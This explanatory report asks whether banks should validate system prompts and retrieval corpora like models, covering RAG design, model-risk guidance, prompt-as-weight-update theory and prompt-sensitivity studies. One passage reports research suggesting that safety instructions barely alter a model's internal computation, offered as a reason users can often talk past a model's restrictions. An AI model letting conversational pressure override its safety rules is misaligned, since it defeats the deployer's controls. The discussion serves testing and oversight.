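# Should system prompts and retrieval corpora be validated like models?

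## What system prompts, retrieval corpora and model validation are

An AI assistant that a company offers to its staff or customers usually combines a trained language model with a system prompt and a retrieval corpus. The model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the company, as deployer, places before the user's words in every conversation. The retrieval corpus is a collection of documents that the system searches for passages to add to the model's input. These parts, together with the search software and its settings, make up the system's configuration, and changing any of them can alter the answers people receive. Companies that test a model carefully before approving it often change the prompt and the documents with far less scrutiny.

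Suppose a bank has an assistant that answers customers' questions about savings accounts. In January the bank's validation team tested the language model and approved it. In March a product manager rewrote part of the system prompt because customers had complained that the answers were too long. The retrieval corpus holds fee schedules, account terms and help articles, and several departments add or replace files in it every working day. The bank has to decide which of these changes need approval. If every change must go through the same validation as the model, the bank can't correct a wrong fee on the day somebody notices it. But if none of them needs approval, by summer customers will be using a different system from the one approved in January.

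### One question through the system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using passages from a retrieval corpus placed in its input. Aalto University's *Knowledge, Retrieval, and Evaluation*, a set of course notes, divides a typical RAG system into a part that indexes documents and a part that answers questions. To index the documents in advance, software cuts each one into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks on similar subjects have similar vectors. *Generative AI Enhanced Financial Risk Management Information Retrieval* (2025) applies this design to financial regulation, where staff have to find the relevant rule in a large body of text.

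Now a customer asks what she will lose by closing a two-year fixed account early. The retriever, the search component that selects which passages reach the model, converts her question into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *d* of every chunk. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

score(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The retriever keeps the few chunks with the highest scores, perhaps five. The research firm Forrester notes that plain keyword search is a viable alternative to vector search. The software then combines the question and the chunks into a single input, often adding an instruction such as to rely only on the chunks. A Manning textbook calls this step augmentation. The system prompt goes in front, and the model generates its answer from all of this text.

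The dependence is easier to see in symbols. The model draws an answer *y* from a probability distribution

*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *s*, *R*(*x*, *C*), *x*)

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the system prompt, *x* for the customer's question, *C* for the corpus and *R* for the retriever. In January the validation team tested the system with one version of *s* and one state of *C*, or with neither, if it tested the model on its own. Since then θ has stayed where it was and the other terms have moved.

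Two faults could now reach the customer. Suppose the bank doubled its early-closure charge last week, and a colleague uploaded the new fee schedule without deleting the old one. The two documents are nearly identical, so the retriever scores them about equally and may well pass the old one to the model, which will then state the old charge. Or suppose the March edit limited answers to two sentences. The answer may then give the right charge but omit that closure is free within the first fourteen days. Neither fault lies in the weights, so repeating the January tests on the bare model would not reveal them.

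### Who can change each part

A bank that rents its model from a vendor cannot change the weights. It chooses a version, and the vendor decides when to retire that version and offer another. A bank that runs its own copy of a model can train it further, but this takes data, computing time and specialists. Either way, a change of weights is easy to notice and has a date and a budget, so a bank can easily require approval for it.

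A writer can edit a system prompt in minutes. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, describe this text as the main control mechanism that product teams have over an application built on a language model. They collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, and those for narrow, embedded assistants, probably the most similar to the bank's, averaged 1,368. By their rough automatic classification, about 58% of the words concerned tools and procedures and about 5% safety policy, which is why they liken the prompts to configuration files. Most of the collection is leaked or reconstructed text that nobody can authenticate, but the prompts for Claude models are reliable because their developer, Anthropic, publishes dated versions. Across twelve releases for the mid-sized Sonnet models in less than two years, each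 step added or removed 1,319 words on average, while the net growth was only 362. Most of the editing was therefore replacement, which a comparison of lengths would have missed.

A prompt can also become wrong without anyone editing it. Patsakis and colleagues counted the web addresses, dates, version numbers and model names written into the prompts, all of which can become outdated. They also found 286 files containing language asking for both brevity and thoroughness. These instructions may not conflict, since one may apply to summaries and the other to code, but later editors have many chances to upset the balance an earlier editor struck.

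More people can change the corpus than any other part of the system. The software company Red Hat describes retrieval as a second system alongside the model, one that manages knowledge independently of generation. This design is attractive because a bank can correct a fee without retraining anything. But anyone with permission to save a file to the right folder can also change what the assistant tells customers. That person may work in a department with no connection to the AI team and may not know that the assistant uses the folder.

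Engineers control the retriever and its settings, such as chunk size and the number of passages it passes to the model. They change these less often, but a change affects every question. A new embedding model, for instance, requires new vectors for the whole corpus and may rank the same documents in a different order.

### Curated and open corpora

A bank's control over its documents depends on who can add them. A curated corpus holds only documents that the deployer approves, so a bank can list its contents, keep old versions, and check a new fee schedule before the assistant can retrieve it. An open corpus, such as the web, holds whatever others publish. Incoming customer emails that an assistant searches are also an open corpus, because outsiders write them.

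Approving individual documents makes sense only for a curated corpus, because nobody at the bank can review the whole web. For an open corpus, the bank can restrict which sites the retriever searches, test how the assistant handles false or hostile passages, and monitor the answers. It is then approving how the system handles documents that no one at the bank has seen yet.

Many real collections fall somewhere between curated and open. An internal wiki that four thousand employees can edit looks curated to people outside the bank, but it behaves much like an open corpus. The useful test is whether someone with the authority to refuse a document looks at it before it enters the collection.

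### What validation means in banking

Banks use models to lend money, price securities and set aside capital, and they have the most developed practice of checking them. This checking, called validation, tests whether a model performs as intended and finds its limits, both before and during use. For fifteen years the main American text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative AI. Both versions divide the work of validation in the same way.

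One part of validation is evaluating conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the model's design, the evidence for its methods and assumptions, and the data its developers chose. They may also run a sensitivity analysis, changing inputs slightly to see how much the outputs change. An unexpectedly large change suggests an unstable model. For the bank's assistant, reviewers would also ask why the prompt is worded as it is. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) includes prompt engineering in this evaluation, as part of reviewing how developers specified the model.

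Outcomes analysis compares what the model produced with what then happened. A trading desk's model may forecast a loss that the desk should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and after a year the bank can count the days when losses exceeded it. For adjusted models, the Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended running the old and new models against the same outcomes and reconsidering if the new one does no better. The bank could test the March edit the same way, by putting the same few hundred questions to the assistant under both prompts. But later events don't reveal the right answer to a question about account terms, so somebody has to write the reference answers and decide what counts as a match.

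Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as products, clients and markets change. In the 2011 text, it included verifying that incoming data remained accurate and complete, and reviewing each model at least once a year. Of the three elements of validation, this one best fits a corpus that changes daily, although a yearly review would be far too slow.

All of this rests on a principle the agencies call effective challenge. In 2011 they said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. In their 2026 wording, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies ask for people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a reviewer who understands the fault in the March prompt has not provided effective challenge if their email about it goes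 unanswered.

The banking definition of a model only partly fits an assistant. The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as having one component that delivers assumptions and data, one that processes them and one that reports the result, and they wanted validation to cover all three. A system prompt resembles an assumption and retrieved passages resemble data, so validation would cover both. But the definition also required quantitative output, and an assistant's prose answer isn't quantitative. For methods outside the definition, the agencies asked only for "a rigorous control process" and didn't specify what it should include.

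A better objection is that the bank should check how documents get into the corpus and leave the individual documents alone. A credit model takes in a different applicant's income every time it runs, and no bank validates each income, only the arrangements that deliver the figure. This is persuasive for one help article among thousands. It is much less persuasive for the fee schedule, which determines the answer to every question about fees until someone replaces it, and so works more like an assumption built into the model than like one applicant's income. The objection is weaker still for the system prompt, which is present in every conversation.

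### Testing, independent review and change control

People who argue about whether to validate prompts often have different activities in mind. Testing by the author means that the product manager tries her new prompt on some questions before releasing it. If she keeps a fixed set of cases and reruns it after every change to see whether anything got worse, she has a regression test. Independent review is validation or approval by competent people who did not make the change and can stop it. Change control is the set of rules on who may alter a component, what they must test first, what they record and how they undo a change.

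A bank can have any of these without the others. It may log every edit to the prompt but test none of them. The product manager may test thoroughly without anyone else checking her work, and a committee may read and approve her wording without ever asking the assistant a question. Someone who thinks a review committee for prompts is absurd may still strongly favour regression tests.

The banking texts call for all three, but not equally strongly. They allow developers to do much of the testing, because developers know the model best. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC added that an independent party must then review the work critically and do some checking of its own. Part of their reason was that people seldom question results that suit them. If the bank judges the product manager by the length of conversations, she has little reason to look for what the shorter answers leave out. The agencies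 also wrote that independence is "not an end in itself" and should be judged by what it achieves, and the 2026 text gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the bank's organisational structure.

The agencies were more concrete about change control. In the 2011 text, they asked banks to ensure that only approved parties could alter a model's code and to keep a log of every change that auditors could inspect. OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for bank examiners, added an inventory recording each model's version and the source of its inputs, and standards for how much validation to repeat after a material change. Regulators have since rescinded the handbook, as the law firm Orrick records in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), though what it described is ordinary good practice. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the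 OCC (2014) also expected banks to give supervisors at least thirty days' notice of planned changes with a material effect.

### What evidence could settle

Almost everything in this scheme depends on what counts as "material", and nobody can tell whether an edit to a prompt or document is material from its size. Adding four words may change none of the answers or a tenth of them. Whether to validate prompts and corpora like models therefore depends on three factual questions.

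Patsakis and colleagues measured how much the wording of prompts changes but left open how those changes affect a deployed system. Experiments can test whether system prompts and retrieval corpora change behaviour enough to matter by holding the model's weights fixed, varying the text and comparing the effect with that of a new model.

A test of such changes is useful only if it catches harmful edits, the bank can afford to run it on every edit, and it raises few enough false alarms that staff don't learn to ignore it. Language models can give different answers to the same question, which makes a small deterioration hard to tell from chance.

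If the author's own regression test finds nearly every fault that an outside reviewer would find, the bank needs the test and a change log but not the reviewer. Independent review may be worth the delay if authors regularly miss faults that outsiders see.

The answers may differ between the prompt and the corpus. A colleague could have reviewed the single March edit to the prompt in an afternoon. The corpus gains several hundred documents a day, too many for a person to review individually, so independent review may have to cover the admission rules and automatic checks, with a person looking only at the few documents, such as the fee schedule, on which many of the system's answers depend.

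## How text given to a model compares with a change to its weights

If a prompt affects a model in the same way as a change to its weights, a bank that validates weight changes has a reason to validate prompts too. Researchers have proved that the two can have exactly the same effect in a simplified network, and have since extended the proof to the designs behind widely used models. The proof holds only under certain conditions, and experiments that write prompts permanently into weights show that these conditions matter a great deal.

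### An exact equivalence for one question

Language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass a vector for each token through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's vector. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the result, first multiplying it by a matrix of weights *W*. A system prompt or retrieved passage can therefore affect the vector for the last token of a customer's question only through attention. The added text changes the vector the MLP receives but not the MLP's weights.

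In July 2025, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that removing the text and changing *W* instead can give the same output. Let *a* be the attention output for a query token *x* with no context before it, and *a*′ the output when context *C* comes first. In a simplified block, this change to the weights replaces the context, provided that *a* is not zero:

Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

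To check the formula, multiply the changed matrix by *a* and use the fact that *a*ᵀ*a* = ‖*a*‖²:

(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa* + *W*(*a*′ − *a*)(*a*ᵀ*a*) / ‖*a*‖²

= *Wa* + *W*(*a*′ − *a*) = *Wa*′

The MLP now starts from *Wa*′, as it would with the context present, so everything after that step is identical.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, *W* has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the context moves the attention output from *a* = (1, 0) to *a*′ = (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), which *W* turns into (2, 1). Since ‖*a*‖² = 1, the formula gives the following matrices, with each inner bracket a row:

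*W* = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], Δ*W* = [[2, 0], [1, 0]], *W* + Δ*W* = [[3, 2], [1, 1]]

The original weights with the context give *Wa*′ = (3, 1), and the changed weights without the context give the same output, (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = (3, 1). The original weights without the context give (1, 0).

Δ*W* has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has sixteen million entries, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it. Dherin and colleagues proved that, of all the changes that give the MLP the same starting point, Δ*W* has the smallest sum of squared entries. Adding Δ*W* also doesn't change the effect of *W* on any vector at right angles to *a*.

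Because of that last property, nobody can save Δ*W* and discard the prompt. Suppose a second customer's question gives *a* = (0, 1) without the context and *a*′ = (1, 1) with it. The correct result is again (3, 1), but applying the change calculated for the first question gives (2, 1), the same result as with no prompt. The second question needs its own change, [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

The change is also temporary. The computer never calculates Δ*W* or alters the stored weights, so the effect ends when the text leaves the input.

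### From the simplified block to working models

Real blocks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The context's effect on attention therefore also reaches the block's output by a path around the MLP, where no change to *W* can reproduce it. A second update, to a vector that the MLP adds at the end, reproduces this part of the effect. Dherin and colleagues derived these updates for a stack of blocks and tested them on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to examples. The outputs with context and with changed weights differed by about a millionth.

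In experiments, adding examples to the prompt reduced test error much as fine-tuning the weights on the same examples did, and the weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in a similar direction to those made by fine-tuning. This is some evidence that the equivalence between prompts and weight changes is more than a way of rewriting the equations, although it comes from small networks trained on a single kind of problem.

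*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) corrected a mismatch between earlier theory and the standard block, in which the skip connection also feeds the MLP. The corrected version covers every token position and every block, and includes layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. It still needs only a rank-one change to the weight matrix and a change to a vector. Innocenti and Achour tested it on small regression transformers and considered only one step of text generation.

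Many current models lack the added vector that this solution changes. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other parameters that can make up for the missing vector, such as a scaling factor in Google's Gemma models and the MLP's output matrix in Meta's Llama models. They tested the method on a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, using a prompt that asked for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step they computed new weights, removed all the preceding text and compared the next token with the original model's. Every token matched in high-precision arithmetic. In a common lower-precision format, 87.5% matched, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

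The test also shows that the equivalence is limited. Generating a single sentence about Mars required a new set of weights for every token, and each set had to incorporate both the prompt and the tokens already written. Goldwaser and colleagues add that the equivalence doesn't show that a model makes such updates internally.

### Writing a prompt permanently into the weights

The case for treating prompts and weight changes alike would be much stronger if a single weight update could replace a prompt for every question. In *Transmuting prompts into weights* (October 2025), Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues looked for such an update. They ran the same Gemma model on sample inputs with and without an instruction, and recorded how the instruction changed the attention outputs at each layer. They then averaged these differences to get one vector update, and fitted one matrix update as close as possible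 to all the individual ones.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Instruction written into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English, accuracy | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English, accuracy | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital, accuracy | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling an invented 32-entry dictionary, accuracy | 100% | 91% |
| Rewriting toxic comments, share still toxic | 6.7% | 6.2% |

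The update worked best for simple operations and worst for naming capitals. For the invented dictionaries, accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers phrased the lookup differently from the examples used to compute the update. This is a serious weakness for a bank, because its customers will phrase the same question in different ways.

The same passage can affect a model very differently depending on whether it is placed in the prompt, as a retrieved document is, or used to train the weights. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model a passage and then asked questions about it. With the passage in the prompt, the model answered 87.7% of the questions correctly. When they instead trained the weights on the passage for one step and removed it from the input, accuracy was 47.3%. Preparing the model in advance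 to learn better from such steps raised accuracy to between 58.6% and 72%, depending on the method. One step is very little training, so these results don't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning in general.

In November 2026, Skianis and Likas published the closest comparison, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, access to the weights of a much smaller model. Each frontier model received sixteen examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and had to rewrite the weights, without ordinary training, so that the small model could do the task with no examples in its prompt. In finished runs, the rewritten models averaged between 88.5% and 93% accuracy, depending on which frontier model rewrote them. The original small model scored about 89 to 90%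 with the sixteen examples in its prompt.

The two gave similar results on that test, but they differed when the layout changed from "Input" and "Output" to a question and an answer. Accuracy fell to 13% for the models that Fable 5.1 had rewritten, compared with 89% for the original model with its prompt. Many of the edits had added a few units that reacted to the prompt's layout rather than to the task. When GPT-6 Astra was shown four wordings and scored on all of them, the average accuracy of its edits across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%. On five other wordings, its edits reached 20.9%, compared with 79.9% for examples placed in the prompt in the same wording.

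Some edits also damaged unrelated abilities. Those by Gemini 4 Argon lowered the small model's accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 percentage points, even when that model's prompt included examples. Such an edit stays in the weights until someone restores the old ones, whereas deleting a prompt removes its effect.

Skianis and Likas used short word and number tasks for their main comparison, and one editor's average fell to 80.5% when they counted its unfinished runs. Their result still matters for testing because two systems can score almost the same on a fixed set of cases and behave very differently when the wording changes. A bank therefore can't infer from equal scores that a change had no effect.

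### Behaviour that no prompt can produce

Those experiments start with a prompt and look for weights that match it. Starting with a change to the weights and looking for a matching prompt can also fail, because some changes have none.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2023) describes this limit using the reachable set, a concept from control theory. For a fixed model and a given starting text, the reachable set contains every output that some prompt can produce. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, uses the concept to distinguish prompting, which searches within the reachable set, from fine-tuning, which changes the set itself.

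Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict tosses of coins whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. They then wanted good predictions for a coin that lands heads one time in five. A prompt can achieve this, at least for an ideal predictor. If the prompt contains 100 tosses with 20 heads, its estimate of the chance of heads is 21/102, or about 0.206, and longer prompts with the same share of heads bring the estimate closer to 0.2.

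Their second target was a coin whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. No prompt works here, because more tosses make the predictor more certain of a single value, and no sequence of tosses can rule out the middle values while leaving both 0.2 and 0.8 possible. Changing the weights did solve the problem. Large language models are far messier than this example, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say which tasks count as new at that scale.

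Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved a more general limit for prompts made of ordinary text. If the prompt's length can grow only moderately with the length of the answers, no transformer with fixed weights can solve every task. This is partly because a long enough list of questions has more possible sets of answers than there are prompts of the permitted length.

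These limits give a bank only modest reassurance because they concern skills that the model lacks, and a model needs no new skill to quote last year's charge from an old fee schedule. The range of outputs that a prompt can produce is also very large. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and found that a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model output the correct next token more than 97% of the time. They also concluded that a prompt may be able to produce an output even if its initial probability is low. A single edit to the text given to the model may therefore produce an answer that never appeared in the January tests.

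### Reading a change and undoing it

People can read a prompt, so a reviewer at the bank can put the January and March versions side by side and see that someone has limited answers to two sentences. Comparing two sets of weights gives millions of altered numbers. Skianis and Likas could interpret many of the smallest edits they studied, but this took specialist analysis. The bank can also restore the old prompt within minutes, though if it runs its own model it can reload the old weights too. Prompts and weights therefore differ less in how quickly a change can be reversed than in how easily people can read it.

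Both advantages have limits. Dingler points out that prompts look self-documenting but are not, and that nobody can work out a prompt's behaviour by inspecting it. A reviewer who reads the two-sentence limit may not foresee which facts the model will leave out to meet it. Restoring the old text also doesn't help customers who have already acted on the wrong answer.

### Which instructions alter the computation most

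The rank-one formula applies to any instruction, but the bank can't use it to identify which instructions have large effects inside a model. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured these effects in September 2026 for 17 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 questions through each model with no system prompt and with each of 20 short ones. At every layer, they compared the resulting vectors using a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets have the same geometry. They counted a layer as altered when the average score fell below 0.95. Two halves of the data under the same prompt had an average score of 0.997, so chance differences are unlikely to explain the altered layers.

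Across the 14 smaller models, instructions to adopt a persona altered 50.3% of layers on average, instructions about format altered 44.5%, and instructions restricting the model to a subject area altered 26.2%. Safety instructions altered only 7.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 4.9% for minimal instructions. The order was the same in the larger models. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, for example, persona instructions altered 81.5% of layers and safety instructions altered 9.1%. Length did not explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts.

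A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the model's vectors at any layer with at least 85% accuracy, compared with 21% for guessing. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without reorganising much of their computation around them, and they suggest that this is why users can so often get past a model's restrictions through conversation. They also compared restrictive prompts with one telling the model it had no restrictions. The two sets of layer-by-layer similarity scores had a correlation of 0.997.

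That figure is less alarming than it looks. It means that the two instructions altered the same layers by similar amounts, but they may have pushed the model in opposite directions. The questions covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, where a rule about refusing requests would have had little effect. A small internal change can also have a large effect on behaviour if it determines whether the model answers. A bank therefore shouldn't treat an edit to a safety rule as minor just because it alters few layers. It should test the edit with the requests that the rule is meant to stop.

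The differences between models may matter more in practice. Averaged over all 20 prompts, the share of altered layers ranged from 3.6% in one model to 68.8% in another. A prompt that the bank tested with one model may work quite differently with the model that replaces it, so a new model version is a reason to test the prompt again even if nobody has edited it.

### What the theory implies for validation

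The equivalence is a weak argument for putting every prompt edit through model validation, because it holds for any text before the query token. That includes the customer's own words, which nobody proposes to validate as a new model. The case for reviewing the system prompt and the fee schedule rests on how many answers each affects, which the bank could have recognised without the equivalence.

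The formula also doesn't show how much an edit matters. Δ*W* is larger when the text changes the attention output more, but only experiments can show how much rewording a prompt changes accuracy.

The theory better supports the conclusion that approving a model on its own cannot settle how it will behave under every later prompt. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any prompt of limited length makes a given transformer produce a given answer is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Their proof uses specially constructed transformers, so a particular commercial model may be easier to search. Still, a validation team has no general way to rule out in advance every bad answer that a future prompt might produce. It has to test the model together with the prompt and documents that the bank will use.

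Yu and colleagues also studied how many test cases such a check needs. The number must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length if the results are to carry over to other questions. The prompt for an assistant like the bank's may run to more than a thousand words, so a product manager who keeps adjusting it until it passes a few hundred cases may only be fitting it to those cases. Length matters here because she adjusts the prompt using those cases. If she has never seen the cases, 400 chosen at random from customers' questions will usually be enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, however long the prompt is. A bank may therefore gain more by withholding some cases from her than by giving her more to work with.

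## Experiments that change the wording of a prompt

Researchers test how much wording matters by giving the same model the same questions under different prompts and comparing the scores. Prompt sensitivity is how much the results vary when the wording or layout changes but the meaning doesn't. If the bank's assistant is highly sensitive, a product manager could make it worse just by tidying the system prompt.

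Many studies report the spread, which is the accuracy under the best version minus the accuracy under the worst. If *A*(*p*) is the accuracy with version *p*, then

spread = max *A*(*p*) − min *A*(*p*)

The spread between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of versions tried. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the expected spread is about 2.3 points for two versions, 6.5 for 12 and 8.2 for 30. A bank that makes one edit is comparing only two versions, so it should expect a smaller gap than the headline figures.

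### Formatting and the single separator

Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reviews the results that made the subject well known. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied separators, capitalization and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. Also in 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, using more than 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed how the models ranked.

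The smallest change tested in this literature is a single character. Test prompts often include a few worked examples that show the model what kind of answer to give. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and similar characters as the separator between these examples and changed nothing else. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could put any of the models first in the ranking by choosing the separator. A larger model was no more stable, as accuracy on a test of common sense varied by 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 29.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

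GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU when the separator was "@" and 33.0% when it was "?". Its average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, so the 29 other than "?" averaged about 70.6%. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so most separators changed the score by far less than the full 45.6-point spread. Telling Qwen2.5 7B which separator to expect raised its MMLU score by 14.2 points.

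### Medical questions and 132,000 prompts

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested two general models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and three medical ones, ClinicalBERT, BioLlama3 and BioBERT, on reworded medical exam questions. Some versions replaced words, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", and others rearranged the sentences. On 100 questions per condition, 98 to 99% of responses were valid with the original wording, about 96% with replaced words and 93 to 95% with rearranged sentences.

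Alkaeed warns of changed diagnoses and wrong dosages, but these figures don't support so strong a warning. A valid response is not necessarily a correct diagnosis, and a fall of about five in a hundred is modest. The models are also old, and the experiment reworded users' questions, which a deployer does not control. One example in the paper is still useful. After a change of vocabulary, the model gave the right diagnosis but labelled it "My answer is" instead of "answer", as the prompt had specified. Software looking for the "answer" field would find nothing, though a doctor reading the reply would hardly notice the difference.

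Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, worked on a much larger scale. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, and Qwen-plus answer all 132,000 versions. Grok 4 Fast then scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent ones:

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The standard deviation accounted for 70% of the variation in average scores. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law, but a simpler explanation is that occasional bad answers lower the average and raise the standard deviation, without any law linking quality to stability. If all eleven versions of an instruction score 90 and then one drops to 30, the average falls to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 17.

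The size of the variation is also uncertain. Xie and colleagues told the scoring model that even subtle differences between answers must lead to different scores, which creates some spread by itself. Some of their rewrites did more than rephrase the request, adding typing errors, irrelevant background or vague qualifications. Qwen-plus answered each version only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from the variation that would appear if the model answered the same prompt eleven times.

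To reduce the variation, they added technical terms and explicit directions to prompts and tested the result on 2,000 samples per task. For writing code, the standard deviation of the scores fell by 40% and the average rose from 77.2 to 83.2. For creative writing, the scores also became more consistent, but the average fell from 78.9 to 72.6. The scores probably became more consistent partly because the new prompts asked for something narrower. For example, fewer programs satisfy a request to sort a list with quicksort than a request to sort it by any method.

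### How marking can create sensitivity

Suppose a test asks which of four charges applies, and the right answer is B. The model replies "B" under one prompt and "The second charge, £25, applies" under a reworded one. Both answers are right, but a marking program that looks for a single letter rejects the second. If the model uses the longer form for every question, its measured accuracy could fall from 90% to almost zero even though it chooses the right charge just as often.

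Likelihood scoring can go wrong in a less visible way. The marking program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and records the most probable letter, without letting the model write an answer. Suppose that after the reworded prompt the model assigns 95% probability to "The", 3% to A and 2% to B. The program records A, even if the model would have gone on to write "The correct answer is B."

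Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that errors like these explain much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Under likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote out its answers and another language model judged whether each one matched the reference in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of the four open models also varied less between templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical.

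Automatic marking does not always make results less stable. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. They also had people mark a sample of answers from each benchmark. Those marks agreed closely with the judge's, so it is unlikely that the judge was simply too lenient.

Hua and colleagues varied the phrasing and the answer format but not the separator between examples, so they didn't retest the result from Su and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 79% with one separator and 33% with another, but some right answers may have been marked wrong because of their form. Until someone reads the answers, the 45.6-point spread is weak evidence that the separator affects whether the model chooses the right answer.

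Likelihood scoring can also hide sensitivity. Sadrieh found that it made models look more stable than marking their written answers did. The right option can remain slightly more probable than the others while the model's written answer changes. Sadrieh had trained the models to answer in the expected form, which may be why likelihood scoring did not exaggerate the variation as it did for Hua and colleagues. A deployer should therefore mark what the assistant writes, since that is what customers receive.

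### Answers that change while the average stays the same

In the study by Hua and colleagues, people also marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, which shows how much sensitivity to wording remains with better scoring. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

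Fewer answers change when a deployer switches between only two wordings. Hua and colleagues report an agreement score across templates, Fleiss' kappa (κ), of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. If *a* is the overall accuracy, the average share of questions on which two templates disagree is

(1 − κ) × 2*a*(1 − *a*)

Since 2*a*(1 − *a*) can't exceed one half, that share is at most about 9%. Average accuracy may barely change, because some answers improve while others get worse. If 5% of answers become wrong and 4% become right, accuracy falls by one percentage point.

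Sadrieh measured how much of this variation averages conceal, using four models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and 11 tasks, each with 5 to 15 templates written by people. The measure compares the spread of the templates' average scores with the spread found on individual questions:

hidden share = 1 − (spread of average scores) / (average spread per question)

If a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one wording of a prompt, and only the second with another, both wordings score 50%. The averages show no sensitivity to wording, but whether each answer is correct depends entirely on it, so the hidden share is 100%. In Sadrieh's experiments, the hidden share averaged 54%, ranging from 41% for the larger Qwen model to 66% for the smaller one.

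Marking errors can't explain all of this. Sadrieh read the outputs for six of the most variable questions in a task with two possible answers. The one-billion-parameter model always wrote one of the two options, but across the wordings it chose each roughly half the time. So a bank that compares only average scores before and after editing a prompt may miss that the assistant now gets overdraft fees right and early-closure charges wrong. A new training method nearly halved the variation per question in the two smallest models but had no advantage in the 8-billion-parameter models.

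Rewording can also change how often a model takes a particular action. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested two small models as agents in simulated public services. Each model kept its general pattern of behaviour under every rewording, but the rates of particular actions changed a great deal. In 60% of runs of an education scenario with the original prompt, Qwen2.5 7B generated a statement that it needed an instruction. It did so in none of the runs with one rewording and in all of them with another.

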